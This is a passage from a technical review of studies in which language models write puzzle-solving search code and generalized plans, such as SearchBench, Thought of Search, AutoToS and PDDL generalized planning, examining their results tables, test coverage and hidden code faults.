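| The two-part layout | One function or two, with a new program for every instance |
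| The shared search function | Two-part programs that share one search function, and two-part programs that do not |

The comparison for comments in the examples would need one more control, with irrelevant comments of the same length, because comments also make the prompt longer. The comparison for the shared function would need many repetitions, because a single program determines the result for about 100 instances.

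In the published results, GPT-4 solved many more instances of the water jugs, the traffic map and the magic square with MSMT than with A* prompting. Retries cannot explain those gains, because the tests rejected nothing on these three problems.

Luck might explain the better results on the jugs and traffic puzzles, since each puzzle type depended on one program. However, the low rates with A* prompting suggest that fewer than one in ten of GPT-4's programs for either puzzle were any good, so the chance of getting a good one for both at the first attempt would be below 1%. It seems more likely that the new layout and instructions helped GPT-4 write a better search function, or that the second stage repaired some faults, as it did for the trampolines.

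### The prompt variations in SearchBench

Borazjanizadeh and colleagues varied the examples in two ways. In one experiment they used two, three or four example programs and presented the results only as a chart. Even the shortest prompt contained two commented A* programs, so the experiment did not test prompts without examples or without comments.

In the other experiment, they replaced one of the four examples with a different puzzle from the same category as the test puzzle. For example, the prompt might include a program for one sliding-tile game when GPT-4 had to write a program for the other. They tried this with five puzzles, one from each category, using both A* prompting and MSMT. GPT-4 solved more instances of every puzzle, but at most 15 more.

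The researchers call these improvements small and conclude that puzzles in the same category still need substantially different programs. But each puzzle has about 100 instances, so solving 15 more is a gain of about 15 percentage points. The largest improvement was for the grid of rising and falling numbers, where GPT-4 had originally solved at most about a quarter of the instances. A closely related example seems to have helped considerably with this difficult puzzle. The researchers suggest that such grids are hard to represent as a graph and need a different kind of reasoning from the other puzzles.

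This experiment tests how similar the examples are to the task. It says nothing about the comments, because the replacement program had comments too.

### Removing comments and names

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of comments in a different setting. In *PAL*, OpenAI's Codex model answered questions by writing short Python programs, which a computer then ran. Removing the comments from the example programs but keeping meaningful variable names lowered accuracy slightly on questions about dates and about coloured objects. Accuracy fell further when they also replaced the names with random characters, dropping below that of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting in text. The meaning of comments and names doesn't affect how Python runs a program, so the difference must have come from how the model wrote its programs.

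If SearchBench's prompts work the way PAL's do, removing the comments might hurt performance less than one would expect, because the code still contains names such as "visited_costs" and "goal_state". But PAL's programs were short and needed no proof that a heuristic is admissible.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Compilers*, used pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. In their method, Think-and-Execute, the model follows the outline itself and writes out the intermediate results, and no computer runs the code. Accuracy dropped clearly when they removed the comments and replaced the variable names with single letters. They made both changes together, so the drop may be mostly due to the names. The drop is also less surprising here, because the model had to understand each line to carry it out.

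Both experiments used models that are now old, and neither involved writing a search program.

### Writing a plan before the code

Wang and colleagues tested newer models and separated the written reasoning from the code more cleanly. One model, the planner, writes a short numbered plan for solving a programming exercise. "Plan" here means an outline of a program, not a sequence of actions. The coder, which is sometimes the same model, then writes the program from the exercise and the plan. The plan describes the data structures and the main operations in order, and must not contain code, pseudocode, alternatives or self-correction.

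The researchers used 175 exercises from LiveCodeBench and 217 from Code2Bench, two collections of Python problems. They turned off the models' optional thinking modes, had each planner write three plans per exercise and averaged the results. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed all the tests for their exercise on LiveCodeBench.

| Coder | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6 Sol's plan |
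|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7 | 50.7 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | 66.9 |

Models often did worse when they wrote their own plan before coding. Wang and colleagues compared this with direct coding for 13 models on both collections, and the pass rate fell in 17 of the 26 comparisons. All nine increases came from Qwen3 models and GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, since one LiveCodeBench exercise changes the pass rate by more than half a percentage point, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

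A plan from a stronger model helped much more. With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, the small Qwen3-4B roughly doubled its pass rate, and both DeepSeek models scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol did with the same plans. The format was the same in every case, so the improvement must have come from the plans' content.

In SearchBench, the comments that GPT-4 writes above its own code are roughly like a model's own plan. The comments in the example programs come from experts, like a plan from a stronger model, but they concern different puzzles. Wang and colleagues found large gains when the coder received a good plan for the very exercise it had to solve, and neither kind of comment exactly matches that case. Their results therefore give little reason to expect much from comments alone. However, they used general programming exercises, and a comment may be easier to follow than a separate plan because it sits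 next to the line it explains.

In one of their cases, a correct plan led to wrong code. The task was to add up the smallest and largest elements of all subsequences with at most k elements. Qwen3-8B planned to sort the list and count how often each element would be the smallest or the largest, which avoids listing every subsequence. Its program based on this plan was wrong. Ministral-3-8B wrote a correct program from the same plan, although it had failed without a plan and with a plan of its own. If Qwen3-8B were scored only on whether its code passed the tests, it would get no credit for finding the method.

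### Demonstrations in text

Adding four solved puzzles to SearchBench's text prompts hardly helped GPT-4. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, examined more closely why such demonstrations fail. They tested three models from 2023 and early 2024 on Blocksworld, a standard planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks.

The demonstrations ranged from very general to very specific. One kind explained why the rules allowed each action and what state it produced. Another showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. A third covered only the easiest case, with all blocks already on the table and a single stack to build. The table gives solve rates, in percent, for 261 instances of this easiest case.

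| What the prompt contained | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Solved Blocksworld problems without reasoning | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| An explanation of each action | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| The method for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| The method for a single stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Adding an explanation of each action to bare solutions hardly helped GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and it made Claude 3 Opus do much worse. Showing a method helped all three models. The explanations resemble the SearchBench comments on why a move is legal, while the methods are closer to an example program's overall strategy. This suggests that if the SearchBench examples helped, the strategy may have mattered more than the line-by-line comments.

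Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the most specific demonstration came close to the large improvement. Their figures support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, because the general method did nearly as well with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and better with Claude 3 Opus. Their other tests provide stronger evidence. Across the full range of Blocksworld problems, the general method brought no meaningful improvement. Even the specific method, whose examples had stacks of two or three blocks, became much less accurate as the required stack grew towards 20, although the procedure stayed the same.

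The researchers also checked whether small errors were adding up. They gave GPT-4 Turbo long arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result was a single digit. The model solved all 118 possible one-step problems but still failed on long expressions after seeing worked examples. Stechly and colleagues infer that it had not learned the procedure from the examples. A program avoids part of this difficulty because once the model has written a correct loop, the computer can repeat it any number of times.

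Another test compared correct demonstrations with ones that contained wrong reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people had flipped it or left it alone. It was right 56% of the time without demonstrations, 99% with correct ones and 97% with incorrect ones. When it had to join the last letters of a list of words, it was right 10%, 51% and 48% of the time, respectively. The model seems to have learned mainly to write out intermediate steps, and the steps in the demonstrations did not need to be right.

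That may be reassuring for SearchBench, whose demonstrations contain several mistakes. Besides the faulty arguments in the A* programs, the text prompt has an error in its colour-sorting example. The researchers work through 19 moves correctly, but their final answer leaves out the first. It is uncertain whether such mistakes matter more in code. GPT-4 could ignore a bad argument about a heuristic and still write a good heuristic, but if it copied the faulty water-jug heuristic, the search could return a plan that was too long.

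## Thought of Search and AutoToS: from a human checker to unit tests

In SearchBench, GPT-4 had to write a heuristic, and a bad heuristic often made its plans suboptimal. Thought of Search needs no heuristic, because GPT-4 writes only a successor function and a goal test, a person corrects them, and a standard breadth-first or depth-first search uses them to look for a solution. Katz and colleagues tried this on four kinds of puzzle and reported that the corrected programs handled all 5,884 instances correctly.

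The same group, with one new member, later replaced the human checker with unit tests in a system called AutoToS. Most programs that passed its tests solved most or all of the puzzles, but a program's test results did not always match its success on the puzzles.

### GPT-4 and a human checker

Katz and colleagues first posted their study in April 2024 and presented it that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They objected to methods that call a language model at every step of a search, because these are expensive and can't guarantee a valid plan. For Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, they estimated that calling GPT-4 for every state in their own search would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000. Their fastest program took 0.56 seconds on the same collection.

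The person began each conversation by describing the puzzle and the format of a state, then asked GPT-4 for a successor function and a goal test in Python. If the code was wrong, the person said so or pasted the error message, and GPT-4 revised it. The researchers held five separate conversations for each puzzle, producing 20 programs.

Besides the 24 Game and Blocksworld, Thought of Search and AutoToS used five-by-five crosswords and a collection of logic questions called PrOntoQA. Each crossword clue came with ten possible answers, including the right one, so the program only had to choose words that fit together. In PrOntoQA, a state is a set of known facts and an action applies one rule of the form "if X then Y". The program searches for a proof of a statement and, if it finds none, for a proof of the opposite.

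| Puzzle | Instances | Interactions for the successor function | Interactions for the goal test | Time for all instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,362 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 to 6.8 seconds |
| Crosswords | 20 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5.5 to 346 seconds |
| Blocksworld | 502 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 to 9.7 seconds |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 to 2.5 seconds |

An interaction is one request and GPT-4's reply, and the table gives averages over five conversations. A value of 1.0 means the person accepted the first version every time. All 20 programs had a solve rate of 100%. Their speeds differed widely, partly because some stored states in a clumsier format.

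### What the person corrected

The paper's appendix contains all 20 conversations, five for each domain, and 14 include at least one correction. These are one conversation for the 24 Game, three for PrOntoQA, and all five for both Blocksworld and the crosswords.

Many corrections were just error messages. The lists of crossword answers included words of the wrong length, such as "chores" and "mall", and several of GPT-4's functions crashed on them. Other corrections required an understanding of the puzzle. In three Blocksworld conversations, GPT-4's code stacked a block without marking it as clear (having nothing on top of it), so the program could never move that block again or put another one on it. The person pointed out the missing step each time, and GPT-4 added it.

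In one PrOntoQA conversation, GPT-4 wrote a function that applied all the rules repeatedly until no new facts appeared. That would be enough to answer the question, but it is not a successor function and skips the intermediate steps that make up a proof. The person asked for the immediate successors instead.

The person made mistakes too. In one Blocksworld correction, the person asked for a deep copy of the state (a fully independent one), but the printed code already made deep copies. In the only correction for the 24 Game, the person complained that subtraction and division depend on the order of the numbers. GPT-4's function already handled this by trying every pair in both orders.

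That function did have a serious fault, which nobody mentioned. To find the unused numbers, it kept every number that differed from the two it had just combined. Combining 1 and 4 in [1, 1, 4, 6] should leave 1 and 6, but this code dropped both 1s. Multiplying 1 by 4 led to [6, 4], and multiplying those gave 24. The search would have reported a solution in two actions, when a game with four numbers always takes three. When GPT-4 rewrote the function in response to the mistaken complaint, it accidentally removed the fault by picking numbers by their position in the list.

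The 100% is therefore a joint score for GPT-4 and a person. GPT-4 needed almost no help with the 24 Game, but in Blocksworld the person supplied some of the reasoning about the rules.

### What a perfect solve rate proves

Correct functions guarantee a perfect solve rate only if the search has enough time and memory. That condition is easy to meet in the 24 Game. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair has six possible results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients). That makes 36 states after one action, 648 after two and 3,888 after three, or 4,573 in total with the start state. Katz and colleagues point out on their project page that six starting numbers produce more than 24 million states. A search without a heuristic soon becomes impractical as more numbers are added.

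So if a program fails on an instance despite ample resources, one of its functions must be wrong. But a perfect solve rate does not prove the functions are correct. Katz and colleagues see this as a strength of the method, because any instance that triggers a hidden fault can help with debugging.

One of their own crossword programs has such a hidden fault. Its successor function never checks that an answer has five letters, so it can put "mall" into the fourth row and leave the last square empty, or start the word in the second square. Both moves are illegal, so the function is unsound. The program still solved all 20 crosswords, because its goal test accepts a grid only if every complete row and column is in the lists of answers. An "s" from a crossing word could also turn "mall" into "malls", which is on the list, and the finished grid would be correct.

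The perfect score for the 24 Game may also include an error. Katz and colleagues report that each program solved 1,361 puzzles and correctly found that the remaining one has no solution. They do not name that puzzle, and two other papers give some reason to doubt that it is unsolvable. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same 1,362 puzzles as sorted by how long people took to solve them, which suggests that people solved them all. Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023) reported in *Meta Prompting for AI Systems* that another program written by a language model solved all 1,362, although they now say this figure needs to be verified again.

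A rounding error might explain the missing solution. The numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as follows:

8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24

Because Python rounds 8 ÷ 3, it calculates the answer as 23.99999999999999 instead of 24. Three of GPT-4's five goal tests require exactly 24 and would reject this result, while the other two allow a small difference. If the collection contains this puzzle, and if the researchers combined one of the exact goal tests with all five successor functions, every search would have wrongly reported that no solution exists. Neither condition is certain, but a researcher who accepted that result without checking it could have counted a wrong answer as correct.

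### Tests in place of the person

AutoToS keeps the same division of work but generates the feedback automatically. Cao and colleagues published it in June 2026 at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a successor function and a goal test from a description of the puzzle, which includes an example of a state.
2. A script runs the goal test on a few states that are known to be goals or non-goals. If it gives a wrong answer, the model gets feedback and writes a new version.
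3. The script runs a search with both functions on a few example instances. Each call must finish within a second, and the successor function must not alter the state it receives. Every new state must also pass the partial soundness test, if there is one. If the search ends in a state that is not really a goal, the procedure goes back to step 2.
4. The script checks that the successor function returns certain known successors. If any are missing, the model revises the function and the procedure goes back to step 3.

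Cao and colleagues call the last step optional, because a search with an incomplete successor function can still return valid plans. The rule against altering the original state comes from experience with Thought of Search. A badly written function may build a new state by editing the old one, which corrupts the rest of the search.

For the 24 Game, the goal test has to accept [24] and reject [], [3], [24, 1], [1, 6, 4] and [1, 1, 4, 6]. A function that checks for exact equality with 24 would pass, because none of these states involves a rounded fraction. The completeness test is much more demanding, since it uses ten puzzles and requires the code to generate every successor of each start state and each step of a known solution.

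The feedback after a failed test has a fixed form. If the goal test wrongly accepts [24, 1], for example, the message identifies that state as the cause of the error. It then contains instructions to think step by step about what makes a state a goal, explain "in words" why the function was wrong, and only then revise the code. It also includes the reminder "Remember how you fixed the previous mistakes, if any." When a partial soundness test fails, the message also includes the rule, for example that a successor must have exactly one number fewer than its parent.

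This is chain-of-thought prompting applied to debugging. Cao and colleagues did not test the same feedback without the request for reasoning, so the effect of that request is unknown. The model might have done as well given only the failing state and the rule.

AutoToS still needs a person to choose the format of the states and provide the tests. In a 2025 student abstract, Cao and colleagues described it as "completely taking the human out of the loop", but the 2026 paper claims only to remove the person from the interactions with the language model. Cao and colleagues argue that the remaining work takes knowledge of the puzzle and little or no programming skill. They expect the partial soundness test to be the hardest part to write, so they made it optional.

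### Puzzles, models and limits

Cao and colleagues used the four puzzles from Thought of Search and added Sokoban. They wrote a simple partial soundness test for each.

| Puzzle | Instances for evaluation | What the partial soundness test requires |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 1,352 | The new state has exactly one number fewer |
| Blocksworld | 502 | The number of clear blocks equals the number of blocks on the table |
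| Crosswords | 20 | An action fills at most five squares and never increases the number of empty ones |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | An action adds exactly one fact |
| Sokoban | 11 | The player and the boxes are all in different squares |

The 24 Game has ten fewer instances than before because the researchers used the first ten for the unit tests. According to Chen and colleagues, the instances are ordered by how fast people solved them, starting with the fastest. For the other puzzles, the researchers invented two or three states for each kind of test.

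AutoToS deliberately left out large instances. For example, an existing planner could solve each of the Sokoban puzzles in less than five seconds without a heuristic. Each search could run for up to ten minutes, so a failure most likely means the code was wrong.

The five models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-CoderV2, and Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. The researchers also tried Llama 3 70B, a Mixtral model and a smaller version of DeepSeek-CoderV2, but excluded them for poor performance. The finding that AutoToS works with many models therefore applies only to models that had already shown some ability at the task.

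Each model had five trials per puzzle and could make at most ten calls for each function, so the minimum was two calls, one per function. GPT-4o averaged between 2.0 and 5.8 calls in total, depending on the puzzle, and GPT-4o-mini between 4.8 and 10.0. In Thought of Search, GPT-4 with a human checker had needed between 2.2 and 3.8.

### Solve rates before and after the tests

The next table shows mean solve rates with the partial soundness test. Each cell gives the percentage solved before any feedback, after the soundness tests and after the completeness tests.

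| Model | 24 Game | Blocksworld | Crosswords | Sokoban | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-CoderV2 | 86 / 95 / 100 | 53 / 100 / 100 | 40 / 75 / 100 | 56 / 76 / 96 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26 / 51 / 100 | 0 / 21 / 83 | 40 / 50 / 100 | 0 / 73 / 97 | 49 / 100 / 100 |
| GPT-4o | 70 / 90 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 40 / 60 / 100 | 76 / 93 / 93 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67 / 86 / 100 | 0 / 64 / 79 | 23 / 75 / 100 | 0 / 41 / 82 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
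| Llama 3.1 405B | 75 / 93 / 100 | 0 / 86 / 86 | 80 / 100 / 100 | 36 / 36 / 73 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

The feedback helped. Every model ended with a mean of 100% on the 24 Game, the crosswords and PrOntoQA, but only two did on Blocksworld and none did on Sokoban.

Cao and colleagues say in their abstract that AutoToS achieves 100% on all the puzzles, a figure that refers to the best of five trials. By that measure, the models reached 100% in 19 of the 25 combinations of model and puzzle before any feedback. The number rose to 23 after the soundness tests and stayed there after the completeness tests. The two exceptions were GPT-4o-mini in Blocksworld, with 83%, and Llama 3.1 70B in Sokoban, with 82%. The mean across trials was 100% in only 5 combinations before feedback, 8 after the soundness tests and 17 after the completeness tests. The best-of-five scores therefore don't reflect most of what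 the completeness tests contributed.

One practical reason to report the best trial is that someone with a validator can run all five programs and keep any valid plan. But a user can't judge from the best trial how far to trust a single program that has passed the tests.

Even the means are somewhat inflated, because each one includes only the trials that reached that stage. In Blocksworld, GPT-4o-mini's mean rises from 21% after the soundness tests to 83% after the completeness tests, but its best program already had 83% after the soundness tests. The mean may have risen because the weaker programs failed the completeness tests and dropped out of the average.

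The effect of the partial soundness test is also hard to judge. Cao and colleagues ran separate trials with and without it, and the solve rates before feedback should have been similar, since no test had yet influenced the code. But GPT-4o's first Blocksworld programs solved an average of 100% of the instances in one set of trials and 52% in the other. Llama 3.1 405B's first crossword programs solved 80% and 40%. These differences must be due to chance, so a similar difference at a later stage is only weak evidence that the test had an effect. The Sokoban results are more convincing, because two of the models never solved any instances without the test.

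### Passing the tests without solving the puzzles

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot push a box into a wall or another box. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a helper function to test whether a square was free, but the function checked only for walls. The player could therefore walk onto a box, and a box could slide onto another. The prompt had included the rule that a square is clear only if neither the player nor a box occupies it.

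Without the partial soundness test, this program passed all the other tests. Its goal test was right about the sample states, and its successor function returned all the successors that the completeness test required, so AutoToS requested no further changes. But the validator rejected every plan, so the solve rate was 0%.

The partial soundness test for Sokoban compares the positions of the player and the boxes, so it would have detected the error as soon as two of them shared a square. When Cao and colleagues included it, the model's programs that passed all the tests solved nine of the 11 instances (82%). GPT-4o-mini's score also rose from 0% to a mean of 97%.

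But the partial test missed some errors. With it, Llama 3.1 405B needed an average of 2.6 calls for Sokoban, so its code usually passed with little or no correction, but the finished programs still failed on about a quarter of the instances on average.

The Blocksworld programs had a different fault. The robot arm can hold only one block at a time, so it must be empty before it lifts a block off another one. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models sometimes wrote code that didn't check this. If the arm was already holding a block, the new block replaced it, and the old one disappeared from the puzzle.

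The partial soundness test cannot detect this. Suppose the arm holds block C, and block A sits on block B, which is on the table. One block is clear (A) and one is on the table (B), so the numbers match. The faulty program then lifts A, and C vanishes. B is now the only clear block and still the only one on the table, so the numbers match again and the test passes.

Breadth-first search makes the fault worse because it looks for the shortest plan. Removing C from the state takes fewer steps than putting it down, so the search will select the illegal plan whenever the goal does not require C. In other instances the shortcut doesn't help reach the goal, and the program returns a valid plan. Cao and colleagues likewise found that some instances never triggered the fault, while others led to invalid plans and lowered the solve rate to far below 100%. They say that later feedback often fixed the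 fault.

In the 24 Game, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-CoderV2 wrote successor functions that lost duplicate numbers, the same fault that nobody had noticed in Thought of Search. A sample feedback message in AutoToS shows this kind of mistake in a step from [1, 1, 4, 6] to [6, 5]. The partial soundness test rejects the step because the new list is too short. Even without that test, the completeness test eventually led to a correction every time.

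A completeness test checks only for missing successors, but it can expose an illegal successor that takes the place of a legal one. Here, the function returns [6, 5] where it should return [1, 5, 6], and the test fails because [1, 5, 6] is missing. In Sokoban and Blocksworld, the faulty functions could return illegal successors in addition to all the legal ones, so the completeness test could not detect them.

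Cao and colleagues acknowledge that, "as with any other software testing, there is no guarantee of test coverage". They also have no proof that the code improves from one round of feedback to the next. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write of "ensuring soundness, completeness". The Sokoban result supports the more cautious statement.

### Solving the puzzles without passing the tests

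The successor function that Katz and colleagues print in the main part of their paper has the opposite problem. Given the state [6, 4], it should return six successors according to the full rules, but it returns only five:

| Operation | Result | Does the function return it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 6 × 4 | 24 | Yes |
| 6 − 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 − 6 | −2 | No |
| 6 ÷ 4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4 ÷ 6 | 0.67 | Yes |

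Cao and colleagues require [-2] as a successor of this state, and their sample feedback for [1, 1, 4, 6] includes two missing successors with negative numbers, [-5, 1, 4] and [-3, 1, 6]. The printed function would therefore fail the completeness test. But Katz and colleagues report that it did as well on the 1,362 puzzles as GPT-4's other four functions, all of which subtract in both directions.

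The omission is harmless. For example, we can make 24 from 2, 4, 6 and 13 as 2 × 13 + (4 − 6), which has −2 as an intermediate result. The printed function can reach the same total without a negative number, as 2 × 13 − (6 − 4).

This works for every puzzle. If a search under the full rules reaches some list of numbers, the printed function can reach the same list with all the minus signs removed. This is true at the start because there are no negative numbers. It stays true after each step. Adding or subtracting two numbers gives, apart from the sign, either the sum or the difference of their sizes, and the printed function returns both. In multiplication and division, the signs don't affect the size of the result. A solution ends with 24, which has no minus sign to remove, so the printed function can reach it too.

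Leaving out the negative differences reduces the results per pair from six to five and the maximum number of states in the search from 4,573 to 2,731. A programmer might do this deliberately to make the program faster.

Two of GPT-4's crossword programs would probably have failed as well. Their successor functions add a word only to a completely empty row or column. Once a word is in any row, every column contains a letter, so the programs can only continue with rows. They can still find the solution by filling the grid row by row, and Katz and colleagues report that both programs solved all 20 crosswords. The completeness test for crosswords, however, starts from a grid that already contains one horizontal and one vertical word. That grid has no empty row or column, so both functions would return no successors.

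In AutoToS, a failure of this kind requires extra calls to the model but doesn't make the final program worse, as long as the revision introduces no new errors. It does affect how to interpret the number of corrections. Cao and colleagues found that most of the feedback to the larger models concerned completeness, and some of that feedback may have been about missing successors that no solution needed.

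## Programs that write plans without searching

A model can write a correct successor function and goal test for a puzzle without knowing how to solve it, because a search algorithm then looks for the solution. A generalized plan is a program that writes a plan for any problem in one domain (a family of problems with the same actions, such as all Blocksworld problems), usually without searching. To write one, the model itself has to find a strategy that works for the whole domain, and extra computing time won't fix a wrong strategy.

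In the Spanner domain, a man walks along a one-way corridor to a gate with several loose nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each can tighten only one nut. A breadth-first search with the right rules would eventually find a plan in which he collects enough spanners before he reaches the gate. In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) print a GPT-4 program that instead sends the man to the nearest spanner, then to the gate to tighten a nut, and then back for another spanner. This works for one nut, but with two he would have to walk back along the one-way corridor.

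### A newspaper round

The Delivery domain is simpler. A robot has to bring newspapers from a home base to every house that needs one. It can pick up a paper at the home base, move between any two places, and deliver a paper.

GPT-4's strategy was to serve one house at a time: pick up a paper, take it to the house, deliver it and return. In simplified form, the program looks like this:

```python
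def write_plan(home, houses, papers):
    plan = []
    for house in houses:
        paper = papers.pop()
        plan += [("pick-up", paper, home),
                 ("move", home, house),
                 ("deliver", paper, house),
                 ("move", house, home)]
    return plan
```

The program returns eight actions for two houses, and for 30 houses it runs the same loop 30 times. A breadth-first search would have to track which houses already have a paper, and 30 houses allow more than a billion combinations.

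The strategy is correct but wasteful. The rules do not limit how many papers the robot can carry, so it could pick them all up first and then go from house to house. For n houses, that takes 3n actions instead of 4n.

### GPT-4 on seven domains

Silver and colleagues posted their study in 2023 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2024. Their procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4 received the PDDL definition of a domain and two example tasks, and wrote a short summary in words.
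2. The next prompt stated that a simple strategy "without using search" existed and asked for it. In early trials without that phrase, GPT-4 often proposed a search.
3. GPT-4 turned the strategy into a Python function.
4. A script ran the function on the training tasks, with 30 seconds for each. If it crashed, ran out of time, or returned a badly formatted or invalid plan, GPT-4 received the error and revised the code, up to four times.

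The researchers then ran the program on 30 tasks that GPT-4 had not seen, again allowing 30 seconds for each. Most were much larger than the training tasks.

| Domain | What a plan must do | Objects in training tasks | Objects in held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Bring newspapers to houses | 9–17 | 70–100 |
| Forest | Cross a grid with hills and water | 64–100 | 100–144 |
| Gripper | Carry balls between rooms with two grippers | 20–30 | 60–80 |
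| Ferry | Ship cars between islands, one at a time | 13–20 | 30–50 |
| Heavy | Stack items in a box, heaviest first | 3–10 | 100–250 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 9–15 | 30–60 |
| Miconic | Take passengers to their floors by lift, in several buildings | 6–30 | 11–150 |

The next table gives the mean percentage of held-out tasks solved in each domain, over ten conversations per domain. The bottom row averages the seven domains.

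| Domain | Full procedure | No summary or strategy in words | No debugging | No meaningful names | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Forest | 100 | 100 | 62 | 11 | 32 |
| Gripper | 90 | 80 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Ferry | 80 | 20 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | 60 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Spanner | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miconic | 1 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 62 | 55 | 24 | 4 | 5 |

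Nearly every program either solved all the training and held-out tasks, or failed a training task and solved no held-out tasks. The 90% for Delivery therefore means roughly that nine of the ten conversations ended with a working program. Passing the training tasks predicted success much better here than passing SearchBench's three unit tests did, probably because each training task runs the whole program and a validator checks the finished plan.

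PG3, an older method that does not use a language model, solved every held-out task in six of the domains but none in Heavy. Its restricted programming language cannot express "the heaviest item overall", while GPT-4 could use all of Python.

### What the summary and the feedback added

The comparison without a summary also left out the request for a strategy in words, so the summary's effect can't be separated from the effect of that request. GPT-4 was still told in the prompt that a simple strategy existed.

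With both steps, about six more of the ten Ferry conversations succeeded, but four fewer of the Heavy ones did. The difference for Gripper was about one conversation, and even the difference for Heavy could be chance.

In Miconic, when GPT-4 was asked to describe its strategy in words, it nearly always proposed sweeping each lift from the bottom floor to the top and back. This is easy to describe, but the program has to put each building's floors in order, and GPT-4 often failed to write that part. Without that request, it often moved one passenger at a time, which is easier to program.

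It is unclear whether the easier strategy worked better. The paper reports an average of 13% for Miconic without the summary, but elsewhere gives 0% as the best result of any conversation. For Spanner, it reports an average of 0% and a best result of 100%. The figures would be consistent if the researchers had accidentally swapped the two averages.

Without debugging, the average solve rate fell from 62% to 24%. Crashes and badly formatted plans made up 53% of the errors on training tasks, invalid plans 34% and timeouts 13%. Silver and colleagues found that GPT-4 usually made small, local corrections. They suggest that starting a new conversation may be necessary if the program's basic structure is wrong.

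### Checking the strategy before writing the code

In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) tried to correct bad strategies before the model turned them into code. The study appeared in the ICAPS proceedings in June 2026.

In one procedure, the model writes its strategy as pseudocode, then works through the pseudocode itself, without running code, to write a plan for each of six small debugging tasks. A validator checks the plans. If one fails, the model explains which part of the strategy caused the error and why before revising the strategy, which it can do up to five times. For Logistics, a domain with trucks and planes, one strategy omitted unloading a package from the truck at the airport. The model identified the omission after the validator rejected its plan.

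This check is indirect because a model can make a mistake while following a correct strategy. It could also fill in a step that the strategy leaves out.

The model then writes a program and debugs it on the same six tasks, again explaining each error before correcting it. If no version solves all six, the model writes a new program from the same strategy. In the main setting, it can write three initial programs and revise each up to six times.

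Stein and colleagues tested programs on Silver and colleagues' seven domains and ten others, including Blocksworld, Logistics and Transport. Each program had 45 seconds per task. The researchers shuffled the objects and facts four times, and a program had to succeed with every order. The table gives average solve rates, in percent, over all 17 domains and three runs.

| Model | Silver and colleagues' procedure | New procedure | Only one initial program | No strategy debugging | No explanation of code errors |
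|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 60 | 40 | 49 | 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 48 | 45 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 39 | 64 | 65 | 59 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 82 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Stein and colleagues conclude that all three additions are necessary for good results across domains and models. The averages support this only for explaining code errors, which helped all three models. Strategy debugging helped GPT-4o and Qwen3 but not Llama. Extra initial programs accounted for most of GPT-4o's gain but made almost no difference for Qwen3. For DeepSeek, part of the improvement came from smaller changes to the old procedure, since the researchers' own version of that procedure reached 68%.

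The original seven domains were also relatively easy. With the old procedure, GPT-4o averaged about 60% on them but 21% on the other ten.

Newer models can solve the domains that GPT-4 failed on in 2023. In a second setting, with five initial programs and three revisions each, DeepSeek solved all the Miconic and Spanner tasks in all three runs. It did poorly on Rovers (35%) and Beluga (24%).

### Removing the names

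Renaming actions and objects doesn't change how PDDL works, but when Silver and colleagues replaced all names with labels such as "predicate1", GPT-4's average fell from 62% to 4%. The names might help because their meanings are informative ("heavier" is a clue to how to stack a box) or because they match a domain in the model's training data.

Stein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the seven domains new but meaningful names, such as turning the ferry into a squirrel that carries nuts between trees. GPT-4o averaged 76% with the original names, 76% with the new ones and 35% with numbered labels. This suggests that the meaning of the names matters more than their familiarity. Results for single domains are less stable, with only three runs each. Hiking (the Forest domain under another name) rose from 33% to 100%, and Spanner fell from 33% to 0%.

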